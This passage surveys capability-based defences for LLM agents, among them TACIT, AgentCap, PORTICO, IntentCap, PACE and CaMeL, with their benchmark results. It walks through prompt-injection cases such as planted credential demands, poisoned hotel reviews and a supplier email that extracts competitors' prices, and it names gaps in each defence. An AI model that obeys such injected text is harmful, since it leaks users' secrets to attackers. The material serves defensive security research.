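*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, called TACIT, for "Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types". An agent connects to TACIT through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for offering tools to agents, and sends it programs written in Scala, a language Odersky designed. TACIT runs a program only if the Scala compiler accepts it, then returns the output to the model. Otherwise, the model gets the compiler's errors and can try again.

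TACIT's trusted components are the compiler, its own library and, optionally, a small LLM on the user's machine. The cloud-based model that writes the programs is untrusted. If that model reads a secret file, the secret has already reached the company that runs the model, so TACIT has to keep secrets out of the model's context.

An agent that writes capability-safe code must have no other way to reach the machine. The README for lampepfl's *TACIT* recommends switching off the agent's built-in file, shell and network tools. With those tools on, the agent could bypass TACIT, just as a widget can bypass a membrane if it can reach the real `document`.

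### Capture sets

In E, nobody can tell from the outside which references a function holds, which is why Cassie had to create Max's calculator herself. Scala has an experimental feature, capture checking, that puts this information into a function's type:

```scala
val save = (s: String) => report.write(s)  // String ->{report} Unit
val tidy = (s: String) => s.trim           // String -> String
```

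Here `report` is a handle to a file. The type of `save` means it takes text, returns nothing useful (`Unit`) and may use `report`. The names in braces are its capture set, an upper limit on the capabilities it can use. The capture set of `tidy` is empty, so it is a pure function, which can compute a result from its input but can't write a file, contact a server or print. The compiler works out these sets itself, and it rejects any program that passes `save` where the receiving code requires a pure function.

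Joe-E could already guarantee purity for a whole method, as with the HTML parser, while Scala can guarantee it for a single line in a program that otherwise has access to files.

### A file handle that cannot leave its block

An agent's program gets access to files by asking for a folder:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  access("/project/notes.txt").read()
}
```

TACIT creates a handle for the folder, runs the block in braces with it, and then invalidates it. The program may keep the text it has read, but not the handle. If the block returned a function that reads another file later, the function's type would have the handle in its capture set. The handle doesn't exist outside the block, so that type would be invalid there, and the compiler rejects the program. In one test, an agent ran into this rule when it tried to return a list of file entries that each held the handle.

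A caretaker can also cut off access, but only at run time, so a program can keep a revoked caretaker and fail when it tries to use it. With capture checking, the compiler rejects such a program. TACIT still needs a run-time check for paths, because the compiler can't always determine which file a string will name.

### The Classified wrapper

The user or administrator marks some folders as secret. When a program reads a file there, it gets the text inside an object of type `Classified`. The object's `map` method accepts only pure functions, applies them to the text and wraps the result again, and no method gives agent code the text itself.

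One agent in the tests tried to print a GitHub key. In slightly adapted form, its program was:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/project") {
  val key = readClassified("/project/secrets/github.txt")
  key.map { k => println("The key is " + k) }
}
```

1. `println` needs a capability for output, so the function in the third line captures that capability.
2. The compiler infers the type `String ->{io} Unit` for the function, where `io` stands for the output capability.
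3. `map` requires `String -> Unit`, with an empty capture set.
4. The types don't match, and the compiler rejects the whole program. TACIT never opens the file.

The agent could also have written `println(key)`, which compiles. TACIT has two output channels, one to the model and one to the user's terminal. The user would see the key, and the model would get `Classified(****)`.

An agent can still do useful work on a secret file. This program summarises a contract:

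```scala
val summary = requestFileSystem("/data") {
  val contract = readClassified("/data/secret/contract.txt")
  chat("Summarise this contract:", contract)
}
println(summary)
```

`chat` sends the wrapped text to the trusted LLM on the user's machine and wraps the answer. The block can return this answer because it is data and captures no file handle. The user sees the summary, but the model that wrote the program sees only asterisks. If the user asks how long the summary is, the model can write `summary.map(_.length)`, and the result is wrapped too.

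The compiler treats `chat` as pure, although `chat` sends text to a second LLM. Its purity is an assumption in TACIT's design, and the guarantee fails if the second LLM keeps its inputs or passes them on.

### Safe mode

These guarantees depend on correct capture sets. In ordinary Scala, a programmer can use a cast to make the compiler treat a value as having a different type, which could drop a handle from the capture set. Safe mode, a restricted form of Scala, forbids unchecked casts, reflection and similar features. It also limits agent code to library functions approved as safe. Scala's developers approve functions in the standard library, and other module authors can approve their own. As in Joe-E, one mistaken approval could undo the guarantees.

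Safe mode has to allow exceptions, because even a division by zero causes one. TACIT catches them at runtime so that a function working on a secret can't leak it through an error message.

Researchers have published machine-checked proofs for the underlying type system, but Odersky and colleagues have yet to prove that safe mode provides the guarantees they want. Enforcement has also lagged behind the design. In March 2026, according to lampepfl, TACIT relied on a validator that searches the agent's code for forbidden patterns, the kind of check that had failed in the SES shim. A later README, which the tool directory Glama reproduces in *TACIT*, adds an option to use the compiler's own safe mode but is inconsistent about whether this is the default.

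### Who chooses the grants

In both example programs, the agent's own code names the folder it will access. Any program can call `requestFileSystem`, and similar functions grant access to commands and internet hosts. In E, by contrast, the loader's caller decides what the new code receives. Odersky and colleagues depart from E deliberately, arguing that a language can allow global capabilities once types show which code uses them. Their approach keeps secrets out of impure functions, but it doesn't limit what an agent does with ordinary files.

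An administrator has to set that limit. The README from March lists no setting for folders or hosts. According to the later README, programs are confined to the server's working directory by default, and the administrator can list permitted folders, commands and hosts. The project has also released ATC, a terminal agent that denies access by default and grants it temporarily or for one session.

The list of hosts is optional, though, and without it a program may contact any host it names. Later versions of the library also let a program post classified text to a host, and they wrap the reply. If the documentation is complete, an injected program could therefore name the attacker's server and send the secret there. The version that Odersky and colleagues tested had no such function, so their results don't cover this case.

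The wrapper also protects "confidentiality, not integrity", as Glama puts it. By default, an agent can overwrite secret files it can't read, including the one that lists who may log in to the machine, but one setting prevents this.

### The safety test

Odersky and colleagues created a sample software project with a folder of secrets and gave it to two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax M2.5. Each model went through 131 trials with wrapped secrets and the same 131 with secrets as plain text. Of the 131, 120 paired one of 12 ordinary tasks with one of 10 injected attacks, such as a fake error message with a demand for credentials. The other 11 were malicious requests from the user, who asked for secrets outright in five and used a pretext, such as an emergency password change, in six. A trial counted as secure if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

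With wrapped secrets, both models were secure in 100% of trials. Without wrapping, Sonnet was secure in 98.5% and MiniMax in 91.6%. Most of the difference comes from the 11 malicious requests, where Sonnet leaked secrets in two and MiniMax in eight. In the 120 injection trials, Sonnet leaked none and MiniMax leaked in three, so wrapping raised MiniMax's security against prompt injection from 97.5% to 100% and made no difference for Sonnet.

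The design should produce a perfect score, because a wrapped secret never enters the model's text and the model can't repeat it, whatever an attacker talks it into. The trials mainly test whether these attacks can exploit a flaw in the implementation. All ten attacks targeted the model, though some included ready-made Scala code for reading the secrets. TACIT's results don't show how it would fare against attacks on the sandbox itself, like those that broke vm2.

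The agents could still do their work with the secrets wrapped. Sonnet completed 99.2% of the 120 ordinary tasks with wrapped secrets and 83.3% without, while MiniMax completed 90.0% with and 88.3% without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that their setup partly caused Sonnet's lower figure, because Sonnet often ran out of turns or time. It also sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection instead of finishing.

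### AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a public benchmark that plants injected instructions in simulated bank, office, chat and travel accounts. Odersky and colleagues adapted it to TACIT and compared their results with the published ones for CaMeL, a defence whose custom Python interpreter tracks where each value came from. Out of 963 attacks on each of two models, one succeeded against TACIT. In the successful attack, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted its reviews to the user, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel in them. One attack also succeeded against CaMeL. The table gives the share of user tasks each system completed.

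| Domain | CaMeL, Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT, Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL, o4-mini | TACIT, o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 52.8% | 56.9% | 62.5% | 59.0% |
| Workspace | 53.8% | 50.5% | 81.4% | 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% | 40.0% | 68.6% | 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% | 64.3% | 74.3% | 68.6% |

With o4-mini, TACIT completed fewer tasks than the other system in every domain and trailed by more than 28 points in the workspace domain, so Odersky and colleagues are being generous when they call the two systems comparable on that model. The comparison also lacks an undefended agent, so it doesn't show how much either system reduces task completion.

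This version of TACIT seems to relax the rule about pure functions. An agent that pays a bill needs the account number from a classified file, and it can use that number only inside `map`. The signature of `sendMoney` includes no capability, and the model's instructions state that side effects inside `map` happen immediately. The protection then comes mostly from having a second LLM, which has no tools, read the injected text instead of the model that writes the program. Whoever wrote the bill could still try to make the second LLM return a different account number.

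### Can models write such code?

Few Scala programs use capture checking, so models have seen little of it in training. On τ²-bench, where agents play customer service staff for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher when writing Scala than when making ordinary tool calls. At most 7.93% of their programs needed a second attempt. Odersky and colleagues credit the typed interface and the compiler's error messages. However, the airline and shop functions require no capabilities, so this benchmark mostly tests whether models can write typed Scala.

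SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs, is a better test because the agent has to reach files and commands through TACIT's scoped handles. MiniMax M2.5, the only model tested on it, fixed 41.7% of the bugs with TACIT and 43.3% without.

### What TACIT leaves open

Odersky and colleagues don't try to prevent wrong answers. An agent may still summarise a contract badly or edit the wrong file in a folder it has permission to change. Side channels such as timing also remain, since a pure function can take longer when a secret begins with a certain letter.

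External commands are a larger gap, because if a program is allowed to start `git` or a build tool, the command runs outside Scala with whatever rights the operating system gives it. Odersky and colleagues advise administrators to allow only specific safe commands and to add an ordinary sandbox.

Someone has to mark the secrets in advance. The later version marks common locations such as `.ssh` and `.env` by default, but a password pasted into an ordinary source file still reaches the model as plain text.

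### Programs with gaps for the model to fill

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, comes closer to E's way of granting access. It lets a programmer write `agent[Double]("apply the tax")` inside a Scala program. When the program reaches that call, a model writes code for it, and the compiler checks the code as if the programmer had typed it there. The code can use only the variables and functions visible at that point. With capture checking on, those are the agent's permissions, and the programmer limits them by choosing where to put the call.

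LACUNA checks the whole piece of code before any of it runs. If the model's code subtracts 50 from a balance and then returns text where the program needs a number, LACUNA rejects the code and the balance doesn't change. A typical Python agent would subtract the money and then fail. The check catches only errors that the compiler finds, so code that compiles can still crash and leave a task half done.

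On τ²-bench, LACUNA solved 76.0% of 392 tasks, about as many as an ordinary agent.

### Agent code in JavaScript

Cloudflare's Code Mode confines the program from outside. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, each run of a model's JavaScript gets a new Dynamic Worker, an isolate with its own heap. VentureBeat's *Cloudflare's new Dynamic Workers ditch containers to run AI agent code* reports that an isolate can share a machine, or even a thread, with the request that created it, so the boundary is weaker than one between separate processes. The program has no Node functions, host credentials or general network access. It reaches outside the isolate through connectors, which are objects such as `github` with methods for particular operations.

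At its outer boundary, Code Mode therefore resembles a loader with a table of grants, and a model can't copy a credential that its program never had. Inside the program, Code Mode enforces no object-capability discipline. The connectors are global names, so any line can use any of them, and a program with a GitHub connector and an email connector can mail out private code. The strength of the outer boundary varies, because Cloudflare (2026) redesigned the package in February to let developers replace the Dynamic Worker with their own sandbox.

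Endo's compartments enforce object-capability rules between the parts of a program. The project presents them as protection against third-party packages and as a basis for programs spread over several machines, rather than as a finished agent system. A host could run an agent's program in a compartment, give it facets and caretakers, and let it create smaller compartments for its helpers.

JavaScript has no capture sets, so a host can't tell whether a function it receives is pure. It could ask for the function's text instead and load that text into an empty compartment, much as Cassie loaded Max's calculator. With the sealer pair from earlier, this gives a rough equivalent of `map`:

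```js
const { seal, unseal } = makeSealerPair();

function mapSecret(box, source) {
  const empty = new Compartment({ __options__: true });
  const fn = empty.evaluate(source);
  try {
    return seal(fn(unseal(box)));
  } catch {
    return seal("failed");
  }
}
```

The host keeps `seal` and `unseal` and gives the agent's program only boxes and `mapSecret`. Because `source` is text, it can't carry a reference, so the function has nothing to send the secret with. The `catch` clause keeps the function from throwing the secret to its caller. Unlike Scala's compiler, this code detects a forbidden operation only when the function attempts it, and other parts of the program may have acted by then. A function can also reveal that the secret starts with "a" by looping forever when it does.

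## Tool handles issued and checked outside the model

TACIT and Hardened JavaScript restrict what programs can do, but most agents only make individual tool calls, often to web services that weren't designed for object capabilities. A host can still limit such an agent by putting a checker between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call in its usual format, and the checker passes it on only if the agent holds a tool handle that covers it.

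The check has to run in code that the model's output can't influence. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a design that puts a signed, expiring token into the model's prompt and tells the model that risky calls require it. The model may ignore this instruction, so the program that runs the tools also checks for a valid token before each such call.

### One payment

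Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an electricity bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AgentCap*, describe a checker for tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol. Someone first writes a policy for the bank's tools. The main parts of the rule for payments are:

| What the rule fixes | Setting for `send_money` |
|---|---|
| Kind of access | Writing to the account's list of transfers |
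| Purposes the agent may declare | `pay_bill` or `send_payment` |
| Lowest trust score allowed | 0.8 |
| Token the agent must already hold | `get_balance` |
| Lifetime of the new token | 30 seconds |
| Calls the new token allows | One |
| Argument that must come from a trusted source | The recipient |

1. The model proposes a `send_money` call with a recipient and an amount, and declares that its intent is `pay_bill`.
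2. The policy engine, an ordinary program, compares the call with the rule. The intent must be on the list, the agent must already hold a valid token for `get_balance`, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source such as the user's request. The agent also needs a high enough trust score, a number that AgentCap lowers when an agent misbehaves.
3. If every check passes, the engine signs a token that names the agent, the session, the action, the resource and the intent. The token is good for one call within 30 seconds.
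4. A gateway in front of the bank's tools verifies the signature, the expiry time and the remaining budget. It also checks that nobody has revoked the token, that the right agent is presenting it, and that it matches the requested action and resource. Then it forwards the call.

The declared intent adds little protection, because the model supplies it and injected text can make the model write `pay_bill`. The check on the recipient matters more. If a planted transaction record contains an instruction to pay an attacker, the attacker's account number appears only in untrusted text, so the engine blocks the payment. The sample rule doesn't protect the amount, so the agent could still pay the electricity company a hundred times the amount due.

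Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that an attacker can control everything the agent reads but can't forge signatures or reach the tools by another route. The token fields they list don't include the call's arguments, so the design also relies on the tool wrapper to send the gateway the same recipient that the engine approved.

Because the token is signed, the gateway can verify its contents without contacting the engine. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes similar tokens for open systems in which agents come and go. A signed token can't change after it is issued, though, so the gateway still needs its own record of revoked tokens and used-up budgets. Other systems keep the permission in a table on the server and give the agent only a label for one row, much as Unix does with file descriptors.

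### Narrower copies for sub-agents

An agent may hand part of its task to another agent. In AgentCap, the first agent signs a child token, which must satisfy these conditions:

```
child's action           =  parent's action
child's resource         =  parent's resource
child's budget           ≤  parent's budget
child's expiry time      ≤  parent's expiry time
child's remaining depth  <  parent's remaining depth
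```

The remaining depth is how many more times agents may pass the token on. When the sub-agent makes a call, the gateway follows the chain of signatures back to the policy engine's token and rejects the call if any link is invalid or revoked. An agent outside the chain can't use the token, even if it can exchange messages with an agent that holds it.

These conditions don't let a parent narrow the resource, so an agent with access to a folder can't pass on a single file. They also compare each child only with its parent. A parent with a budget of five calls could give five to each of two sub-agents, unless the gateway also deducts those calls from the parent's budget. Two forwarders without a shared counter have the same problem.

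*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) allows more kinds of narrowing. In its example, one agent may read and transform a confidential contract and send the result to the user or to an internal store. It gives a formatting agent only the right to transform the text and send it to the user. If injected text makes the first agent try to add an outside web address to the formatting agent's permissions, the checker refuses to create the formatting agent.

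The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) issues a new, narrower token at each hand-over. It is only about 160 lines of Python and calls no model.

### Taking a handle back

Expiry times are a crude limit because nobody knows in advance how long a step will take. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that ties a coding agent's access to the step that needs it. In the paper's example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over into `src/serialization.py`. A task contract, written in advance, grants access to the first file from the start and to the second on request, and forbids access to a file of packaging notes.

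1. The agent asks for the serialization file. PORTICO finds a matching rule in the contract and creates handles with labels such as `g0001:r1`.
2. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
3. PORTICO runs the tests. When they pass, it removes the handles from the list of tools and files that the model receives.
4. If the model repeats the old label, PORTICO rejects the call, although the file's name is still in the model's context.

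Each handle works like a caretaker that stops forwarding calls after a trusted event, such as a test result or a decision by the user. The model cannot close or extend the handle just by writing that the step is complete or that it needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of revocation by building a second system that made the same grants as PORTICO at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems finished all ten runs of one test. The second system allowed all ten attempts to reread a file after its step had ended, and PORTICO allowed none. This confirms that revocation works but doesn't measure how often agents misuse old access, because the test called for the reuse.

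Narrow access also reduced the number of tasks agents completed. An agent restricted to its starting files finished 21% of a set of ordinary coding tasks. When it could request additional access, it finished 87%, compared with 97% for an unrestricted agent. In another 42 runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 and the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or offered no way to reopen it, and some agents never asked for access.

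AgentCap revokes tokens when an agent's trust score falls. The score starts at 0.8, and each refused or suspicious call multiplies it by 0.7. After two such calls the agent can no longer write anything, and after three it loses all access. With the default settings and the sample rule, a single refusal stops payments, since 0.56 is below the required 0.8. Each normal result raises the score by 1% of its distance from 1, so the agent needs 79 normal results before it can pay a bill again. An attacker who can't steal money could still trigger refusals to keep bills unpaid.

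### Live references over a network

Tokens describe a permitted call, and a checker has to interpret the description. Programs can also pass each other references to live objects over a network, as E does through its Capability Transport Protocol (CapTP). Suppose Alice's program sends Bob's program, on another machine, a reference to an object called Carol. Alice's machine enters Carol in a table for that connection and sends the row number. Bob's machine creates a local stand-in for Carol and sends each call on it back to Alice's machine with the row number. Bob can't reach other objects by guessing numbers, because the table contains only what Alice's side has sent him.

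Cap'n Web, a JavaScript library that Cloudflare released in 2025, works in the same way. It is a sibling of an earlier system, Cap'n Proto, whose protocol for remote calls descends from CapTP. Objects of a class that extends `RpcTarget` stay on the machine that created them, and the other side gets a stand-in. After a user has confirmed a bill, a host could give the agent's program an object of this class:

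```js
class Bill extends RpcTarget {
  #transfer;
  constructor(transfer) { super(); this.#transfer = transfer; }
  pay() {
    const transfer = this.#transfer;
    if (!transfer) throw new Error("already paid");
    this.#transfer = null;
    return transfer();
  }
}

const bill = new Bill(() => bank.send("Northern Electric", 84));
```

The agent's program can call `bill.pay()` once. It never supplies the recipient or the amount, so injected text can't change them, and the host doesn't have to work out where those values came from. But the host needs a separate object for each bill, while AgentCap's single rule covers any payment. References also stop working when the connection drops, so a program that reconnects needs another credential to get them back. The model still produces only text, so the program around it has to decide which object each tool call refers to.

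### Checking where the arguments came from

When the agent does supply the arguments, the checker needs to know where they came from. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) presents IntentCap, a system that assigns each part of a call to one source. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and report them as one issue in the GitHub repository `org/proj`. The user's request determines the files and the repository. The workflow instructions supply the steps, the tool's definition supplies the form of the call, and the PDFs supply the contents of the tables.

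An LLM drafts a lease, a short-lived handle for one issue in one repository. A deterministic checker then looks for the repository's name in the user's request. If hidden text in a PDF causes the model to write `attacker/repo`, the checker rejects the lease because that name isn't in the request. It would also catch an accidental error, such as a table heading that ends up in the repository field. Zheng and colleagues assume that an attacker can plant text in documents, tool results and workflow instructions, but can't alter the user's own selections.

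The text of the issue may come from the PDFs, so IntentCap doesn't prevent the agent from publishing something confidential in the right repository. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no checker can prevent this if it ignores what a message contains. Such a checker makes the same decision about a harmless comment and a secret one, so if it allows the first to go somewhere outsiders can read, it allows the second too. In their tests with a small open model, DelegateGuard reduced the runs that leaked data from 38 of 45 to 9, and all the remaining leaks were in public code-review comments.

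*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who also writes the tools' descriptions. In one example, an add-on's code always sends an email, and its written instructions tell the model what to put in it. One version might specify a fixed text and another a password. A reviewer who checks only the code before installation can't tell the two versions apart, so PACE checks each call just before it runs. One check traces whether secrets or untrusted text flowed into a dangerous call. The other compares the call's effects with a capability that is derived from the user's request alone and limits the purpose, resource, arguments, budget and lifetime.

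Li and colleagues prove that a strict version of PACE blocks the data flows it can represent, but they tested a looser version, in which the check on effects can release a call that the check on data flow would have stopped. The strict rule would block most useful calls, because they usually depend on something the agent has read. With only the data-flow check on, the agent completed 13.6% of a sample of AgentDojo tasks, against 76.8% with no defence. With only the check on effects, it completed 64.6% of the sample, and successful attacks fell from 37.4% to zero. The measured security therefore comes mainly from comparing calls with the user's request, and the proof about data flow doesn't apply to the tested system.

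CaMeL also tracks origins, but it uses the word "capability" for something else. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues, a capability is a label attached to a value, recording where the value came from and who may read it. When the agent's program calls a tool, CaMeL's interpreter checks the labels against a policy, and it may refuse to email a document to someone who isn't allowed to read it. A label doesn't let its holder do anything, and nobody can grant access by handing it over. Miller's rules about how objects obtain references therefore don't apply to CaMeL, and CaMeL's test results are not evidence for object capabilities. Labels can catch a program that copies from a confidential log to a public one, which separate narrow handles to the two logs would miss. According to Tran-Truong and colleagues, though, labels alone don't record who holds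 a right, whether it is narrower than the one it came from, or whether someone has revoked it.

### What the tests measured

The table compares each system with an undefended agent. InjecAgent, like AgentDojo, plants instructions in simulated tools.

| System and model | Test | Successful attacks or violations | Completed tasks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 45.6% → 5.1% | Down 3.1 points | None |
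| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo, 949 attacks | 33.2% → 0% | Down 7.2 points | None |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, 1,054 attacks | 23.2% → 8.6% | Down 11.7 points | None |
| IntentCap | 3,746 recorded events from four benchmarks | None accepted | Not run with live agents | None |
| PORTICO, Qwen3-Coder 30B | 85 runs with tempting forbidden files and tools | 100% → 0% | Down 10 points, on other tasks | None |
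| PACE, Qwen-3.8-27B | AgentDojo, worst attack type | 48.0% → 0% | Down 2.9 points | 0 of 30 succeeded |
| PACE, gpt-5.6-luna | AgentDojo, worst attack type | 100% → 8.1% | Down 1.7 points | None |

The systems in these rows were tested differently, so the results can't be used to rank them. AgentCap and PACE both use AgentDojo, but with different models, and AgentCap's figure covers all the attacks while PACE's covers only the most successful type. IntentCap's checker judged recorded events, so no agent could try something else after a refusal. Santos-Grueiro wrote PORTICO's scenarios himself and counted violations against the same contract that PORTICO enforces. In his 14 tasks on real Python projects, no setup broke its contract, including the unrestricted agent.

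The tests may also understate how many tasks would go uncompleted in real use. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao froze their policies before the tests, but they wrote them from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the user tasks, and an administrator rarely sees users' requests beforehand. With PACE, task completion fell by under three points on each full benchmark, but it fell from 66.7% to 33.3% on a sample of 60 tasks from AgentDyn, another benchmark.

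Most of AgentCap's remaining failures with GPT-4o were attacks that a checker can't detect. Some only required the agent to write something misleading, so there was no tool call to refuse. Others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a source that the policy had wrongly left unmarked.

Of the four systems in the table, only PACE faced an adaptive attacker. The attacker was a model that rewrote each injected text up to 50 times and could see which calls PACE had refused and why. It succeeded against the undefended agent in 21 of 30 cases and never against PACE. With so few cases, its true success rate against PACE could be as high as 11.4%. More importantly, all 30 targets were actions that the user's request didn't authorise. Li and colleagues audited 629 pairs of user task and attack and found that 375 of the attacks asked for something outside the request's authority. The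 other 254, about 40%, stayed within it, and the adaptive attacker never tried them.

### Who decides how narrow a handle is

A checker enforces whatever permissions it receives. Tran-Truong and colleagues kept their checker unchanged and varied only the starting permissions. With the narrowest workable permissions, none of 45 attacks succeeded. When they added one outside web address, as an administrator might for convenience, 30 succeeded. When they left out a necessary operation, the checker blocked all 45 legitimate actions. Users will soon report a permission that is too narrow but may never notice one that is too broad.

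Software can find some of these mistakes. AgentCap's analyser lists which permissions one agent could hold together and looks for dangerous pairs, such as access to customer records and the ability to send external messages. In a customer-service policy it found no such pair, but it found that nobody could ever use the permission to delete a customer, because one rule required a permission that another rule forbade. The analyser can't check whether the author marked the right sources as trusted.

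Another model can write the policy, which saves labour and allows it to be tailored to each task. Progent, an earlier system, does this. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attacks, the agent completed 68.0% of tasks, against 78.4% with their own hand-written policies. Progent often allowed only the argument values that the policy-writing model had anticipated. The comparison is a single run by researchers with a competing system, but it shows how a model can write a faulty policy even without an attack.

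IntentCap limits the damage from such errors. Its model can only propose a lease, and the checker rejects any lease that exceeds what the user selected, named or approved. A bad proposal should make the task fail without widening access. This works well when the user has chosen two PDFs and named a repository, since those choices grant access as they would in a powerbox. A request such as "deal with my inbox" names no destination, so either the agent can do very little or someone has to supply the missing details.

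The remaining option is to ask the user each time. DelegateGuard's design calls for the user or an organisation's rule to approve any new outside destination. If the prompts are frequent, people will again approve them by reflex. Santos-Grueiro hopes to reuse contracts instead, and found that eight templates could reproduce the structure of 35 of the 36 contracts he had set aside for testing. He did not measure how long a contract takes to write, or whether two people would write the same one for the same task.

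## Which patterns still hold when a language model is the holder

Suppose a company receives 20 emails, each with an invoice from a different supplier. An assistant built on a language model has to read each email, file the invoice and send the supplier a short reply. One supplier, Mallory, wants to know what her competitors charge. She has no access to the company's systems, but she can write anything in her email, including instructions for the model. The checkers in the previous section would stop her from redirecting a payment, but to learn the prices she only needs the assistant to add a few words to the reply it already has to send her.

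### A row number in place of a reference

A model handles only text, so it can't hold a reference as a variable in E does. A program on a capability-based operating system can't either, and instead names a capability by its row number in a table that the kernel protects. Miller compares this number to a Unix file descriptor.

The assistant's host, the ordinary program that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, can keep a table of the same kind, with the first email in row 1 and the last in row 20. When the model writes the call `read(7)`, the host looks up row 7. If an injected instruction makes the model write `read(21)`, the host finds no such row and returns an error, so making up a number can't forge access to an email outside the table.

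The guarantee lasts only while the credentials stay out of the model's context. If the host gave the model the password to the mail server, the model could leak it to Mallory in one reply, and she could then use it from her own computer. The number 7 is useless to her because only the host can interpret it, and only during this session. *CapSeal* (2026) describes a system that lets an agent use secrets without receiving them as text. Key-management services already let programs use a key without seeing it, but they are designed for trusted programs, and an agent may be following a stranger's instructions.

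The host also has to control which program each tool name starts. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, studied four open-source agents, including OpenClaw, that run on a user's machine and can install add-ons. An add-on can overwrite a helper script so that a trusted tool's name starts a different program. Even NemoClaw, which runs the agent in a sandbox and keeps credentials out of its reach, doesn't prevent this.

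The table can't check that the model has chosen the right row. Unlike Hardy's repaired compiler, a model chooses a row again with every call, and it may write 17 instead of 7 by accident or because of an instruction in an email.

### Three handles for each email

The host can create the handles for one email like this:

```js
function makeHandles(email, folder, outbox) {
  let filed = false;
  let replied = false;
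  return harden({
    read: () => email.text,
    file: () => {
      if (filed) throw new Error("already filed");
      filed = true;
      folder.save(email.attachment);
    },
    reply: (text) => {
      if (typeof text !== "string") throw new Error("text only");
      if (replied) throw new Error("already replied");
      replied = true;
      outbox.send(email.sender, text);
    }
  });
}
```

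The model supplies only the text of the reply, and the host supplies the recipient, the attachment and the folder. `folder.save` also has to set the filename, because otherwise Mallory could give her attachment the same name as another supplier's invoice and overwrite that invoice.

| Handle | What the model supplies | What an injected instruction can't achieve |
|---|---|---|
| `read` | Nothing | Opening older mail, such as a password reset |
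| `file` | Nothing | Changing an invoice or saving anything else |
| `reply` | The text | Writing to anyone but the sender, attaching a file or sending a second message |

These limits cover most of what an attacker might want from an email assistant. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists three kinds of goal: leaking private mail, sending messages in the user's name (such as asking a colleague to approve something risky), and deleting or hiding mail. The assistant has no handle that deletes mail, searches the inbox or chooses a recipient.

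The variables `filed` and `replied` provide revocation, since each handle works once and then stops, however thoroughly an email has misled the model.

### A leak made of permitted calls

Suppose email 14 is from Mallory and email 6 is from a competitor, Harbour Paper. Under her invoice, Mallory has written that her accounts department needs the names and prices on the day's other invoices to reconcile payments.

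1. The model calls `read(6)`, and Harbour Paper's prices enter its context.
2. It calls `read(14)`, and Mallory's request enters the same context.
3. It calls `file(14)`, as the user wanted.
4. It calls `reply(14, ...)` with a text that thanks Mallory and adds Harbour Paper's prices.

The host accepts every call because row 14 exists and the reply is text, is the first one, and goes to the person who sent the email. Each of the 20 suppliers could learn the prices of the other 19, which makes 20 × 19 = 380 pairs of attacker and victim. The host can halve that number by opening one email at a time and closing its reply handle before it opens the next. Each supplier can then learn only the prices in emails opened before their own, which leaves 0 + 1 + … + 19 = 190 pairs. Without that rule, Mallory could also ask the assistant to delay her reply until it had read every email.

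The influence also runs the other way. After reading Mallory's email, the model might tell Harbour Paper that the company has rejected its invoice.

Tests on real models suggest that this is the kind of request to worry about. *ClawSafety* (2026) reports attacks that placed one hostile email among 14 to 20 ordinary ones. Agents immediately flagged requests for passwords or keys, even from trusted senders. The most effective attacks changed only what the agent included in its output, not the actions it took. A supplier would probably succeed less often than the senders in those tests, since agents gave far more weight to a team's manager than to automated messages. But even a low success rate falls short of the guarantee that object capabilities are supposed to give.

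The checkers don't close this leak easily. IntentCap, by Zheng and colleagues, lets text from any tool result fill the body of a message, whichever supplier wrote it. Labels that record who may read each value would have to block every reply once the model has read both emails, because anything it writes might draw on either. The checker by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao refuses a token that would complete a forbidden combination within one session. A rule against reading one supplier's mail while able to write to another would stop Mallory, but it would also stop the assistant at the second email.

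A narrower reply handle would help. If it let the model choose only among three prepared replies, such as "received", "we have a question" and "wrong address", Mallory would learn at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits from the reply. But the assistant could no longer answer suppliers' questions, and the company may have wanted a language model for that.

### A fresh instance for each email

Max's calculators couldn't communicate unless Cassie connected them. The host can treat the assistant in the same way and start a new instance, with an empty context, for every email:

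```js
for (const email of emails) {
  const handles = makeHandles(email, folder, outbox);
  await runAgent(instructions, handles);
}
```

The instance that reads Mallory's email has never received Harbour Paper's prices and has no handle that leads to them. Mallory may control everything it writes, but it can reveal only the contents of her own email and the standing instructions, so the host should keep secrets out of those instructions. The number of overt pairs falls from 380 to zero. The instances can safely share one model, much as compartments can share frozen primordials, because answering an email doesn't change the model. This assumes that the company running the model doesn't add memory that persists between sessions.

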